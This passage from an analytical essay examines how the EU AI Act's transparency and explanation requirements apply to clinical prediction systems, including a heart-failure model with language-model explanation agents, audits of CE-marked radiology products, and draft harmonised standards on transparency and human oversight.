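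Their classification of the system is also open to doubt. They consider it unclear whether the system is a medical device, and conclude that it would not need a notified body in any case. But software that gives doctors information for treatment decisions is in class IIa or above, which does require a notified body, and moving a patient out of intensive care looks like a treatment decision. The company could reply that the software only manages beds. Hummel and colleagues instead place the system in Annex III, among systems that evaluate people's eligibility for healthcare services. If they are right, a patient whom the hospital moves out of intensive care because of a prediction may have a right to an explanation under Article 86. The hospital could start its explanation from a heat map of five features, but a relative would need a doctor to explain the map.

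The second example is the heart-failure system by Yu and colleagues, which is meant to identify patients who could have care at home. It uses named inputs, but its boosted trees are not readable. The compliance claim rests on curves the system draws rather than on the model itself. These show the costs and benefits of acting on its predictions, both for patients' quality of life and for the health service. Yu and colleagues write that the Act requires developers to define, assess and govern risks, and that their cost curves align with this, though they don't cite a specific article.

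The nearest one is Article 9, which concerns risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The health service's spending isn't one of those. Quality of life comes closer, but clinicians on the project chose the costs by agreement, on a scale where −1 is the greatest benefit and +1 the greatest harm. Adding their costs for treatment and for errors gives these totals for quality of life:

| Patient | Care at home | Standard care |
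|---|---|---|
| Dies within the year | −1.0 | +1.0 |
| Survives the year | −0.5 | 0 |

Care at home is better in both rows, and the health service's costs follow the same pattern. On these numbers, a hospital would do best to send every patient home and ignore the predictions. Yu and colleagues present the costs as an example for others to adapt, which is fair, but a risk assessment under Article 9 would have to examine the harm they leave out, which is that a patient who would have survived may be harmed because the hospital treated him as dying.

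The system also uses four language-model agents, built on GPT-4.1, to explain the results in words. They receive the patient's data, the risk score and figures on how well the model performs for similar scores. These inputs don't include how the trees combined the patient's values, so the agents can't report why the score is high. A clinician who helped develop the method rated the agents' accuracy from 1 to 5 on ten synthetic patients. The agent that described how certain the prediction was scored 4.2. The agent that interpreted the cost curves scored 2.1, the one that suggested how to reduce uncertainty 2.3, and the one that advised on future risks 1.7. Two outside clinicians were more positive and found the explanations generally clear.

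Those ratings matter for the Act because Yu and colleagues rely on the cost curves for compliance, and the tool for interpreting the curves was often wrong. The first agent is a better example for providers to follow. It shows the doctor how far to trust the number, which clinicians have asked for since the interviews in Toronto, though it doesn't explain the calculation.

### What products on the market publish

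Both of those systems are research projects. Products already on sale carry a CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that the product meets EU rules. The best-known check of their documentation is *A trustworthy AI reality-check* by Fehr, Citro and colleagues (2024). They searched vendors' websites, scientific papers and the EU's device database for public information on all 14 CE-marked class IIb AI products for radiology then available. They answered 55 questions about each product, scoring each answer 0, 0.5 or 1.

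The median product earned 29.1% of the possible points, with a range of 6.4% to 60.9%. The largest gaps concerned training data, ethical questions such as patients' consent, and the limits on where and for whom a hospital should use the product. A company can document all of these for a neural network or withhold them for a ten-line score. The gaps that Fehr and colleagues found are therefore evidence about manufacturers' habits more than about opaque models.

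The figures suggest that some companies still have much work to do, but they don't show that these products would breach the AI Act. Article 13 requires manufacturers to inform the hospitals that use their products, not the public, and a hospital may receive documents that never appear on a website. Antonissen and colleagues (2025) found peer-reviewed papers on 66% of 173 CE-marked radiology products in 2023, up from 36% of 100 products in 2020. Most of the papers measured accuracy, so they would help a provider with Article 15 but offer little evidence on whether doctors can interpret the outputs.

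### Standards and guidelines that could settle the disputes

The Act doesn't give a definite answer on whether a network needs an interpretation tool, but harmonised standards may. These are European technical standards that the Commission cites in the EU's Official Journal. If a company follows one, its product is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. Following them is voluntary, but a company that doesn't has to prove compliance some other way.

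CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, are writing the AI standards through a joint committee. According to Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, the committee has published 18 standards and has 35 in development. The first to be cited was EN 18286, on quality management, which the Commission announced on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. It covers a company's procedures and is unlikely to settle what a doctor should see on a screen.

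The standards that matter most for explanation belong to a series called the AI trustworthiness framework, or prEN 18229, where "pr" marks a draft:

- Part 1, on logging, went out for public comment on 28 May 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*.
- Part 2, on transparency, was still a draft on 3 November 2026, when VDE's *Transparency requirements for high‑risk AI systems* (2026) described it.
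- Part 3, on human oversight, appeared as a draft in Germany on 7 August 2026, and DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) gives 7 October as the end of the German comment period.

The published scope of part 2, on StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* page, covers "terminology, concepts, requirements, and guidance" on transparency. The document isn't specific to any sector, and its scope doesn't mention explanation. VDE, a German engineering association that also sells advice on the Act, says explainability supports transparency by making a system's internal logic understandable. It concludes that Article 13 requires "clear explanations", which goes beyond the article's wording. If part 2 took the same position, the developers' first premise would become much stronger in practice, because a well-documented network with no explanation of its outputs would lose the presumption of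 conformity.

More is public about part 3, because DIN, the German standards body, has released the table of contents. The draft's section "Interpretation of outputs and interpretation tools" covers support and training material for the people a hospital assigns to oversight. It takes up about a page, whereas the rules for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in public places, take up more than two. The headings don't show whether support means the reasons for each result or only help in reading the scale. The section just before it is on automation bias and has a heading for testing. If the final standard requires such tests, the result could depend on whether clinicians notice a model's mistakes, so an opaque model could pass and a readable score could fail.

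Neither part will cover questions specific to medicine. The *AI trustworthiness framework* page from BSI, the British standards body, describes part 3 in the same sector-neutral terms as part 2, so the two parts are unlikely to identify the kind of field-specific need that, in Schnurr's view, would justify requiring an explanation method. An existing transparency standard, EN ISO/IEC 12792, doesn't fill this gap. iTeh Standards' *EN ISO/IEC 12792:2025* (2025) describes it as a common vocabulary for disclosures that doesn't prescribe steps for making them.

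CEN and CENELEC's procedures may also limit how far critics can change the drafts. A standard normally goes through public comment and then a formal vote. In October 2025, to speed up the AI standards, CEN and CENELEC (2025) allowed the committee to skip the formal vote if the first round is positive, and to deal with the comments in the next version. They called this measure exceptional and temporary. If it applies to part 3, a hospital doctor who objected in September that the page on interpretation lacked detail may see her objection addressed only in a second edition.

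Outsiders also find it hard to follow the drafting. DIN charges at least €105.20 for the draft of part 3. On 27 November, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission for more openness in how the standards bodies develop AI standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

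*Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists guidelines that the Commission planned to develop during 2026, including sets on the high-risk requirements, the obligations of providers and deployers, and responsibilities in the supply chain. The first could state whether Article 13 requires reasons for individual outputs, and the third could state whether an open licence counts as a written agreement. The draft guidelines that the Commission published on 19 May 2026 address the prior question of which systems are high-risk, according to Data Protection Report (2026), a law firm's blog. Guidelines on the requirements would not bind a court, but notified bodies would probably follow them, and a company choosing between a score and a network will have to satisfy a notified body long before any dispute reaches court.
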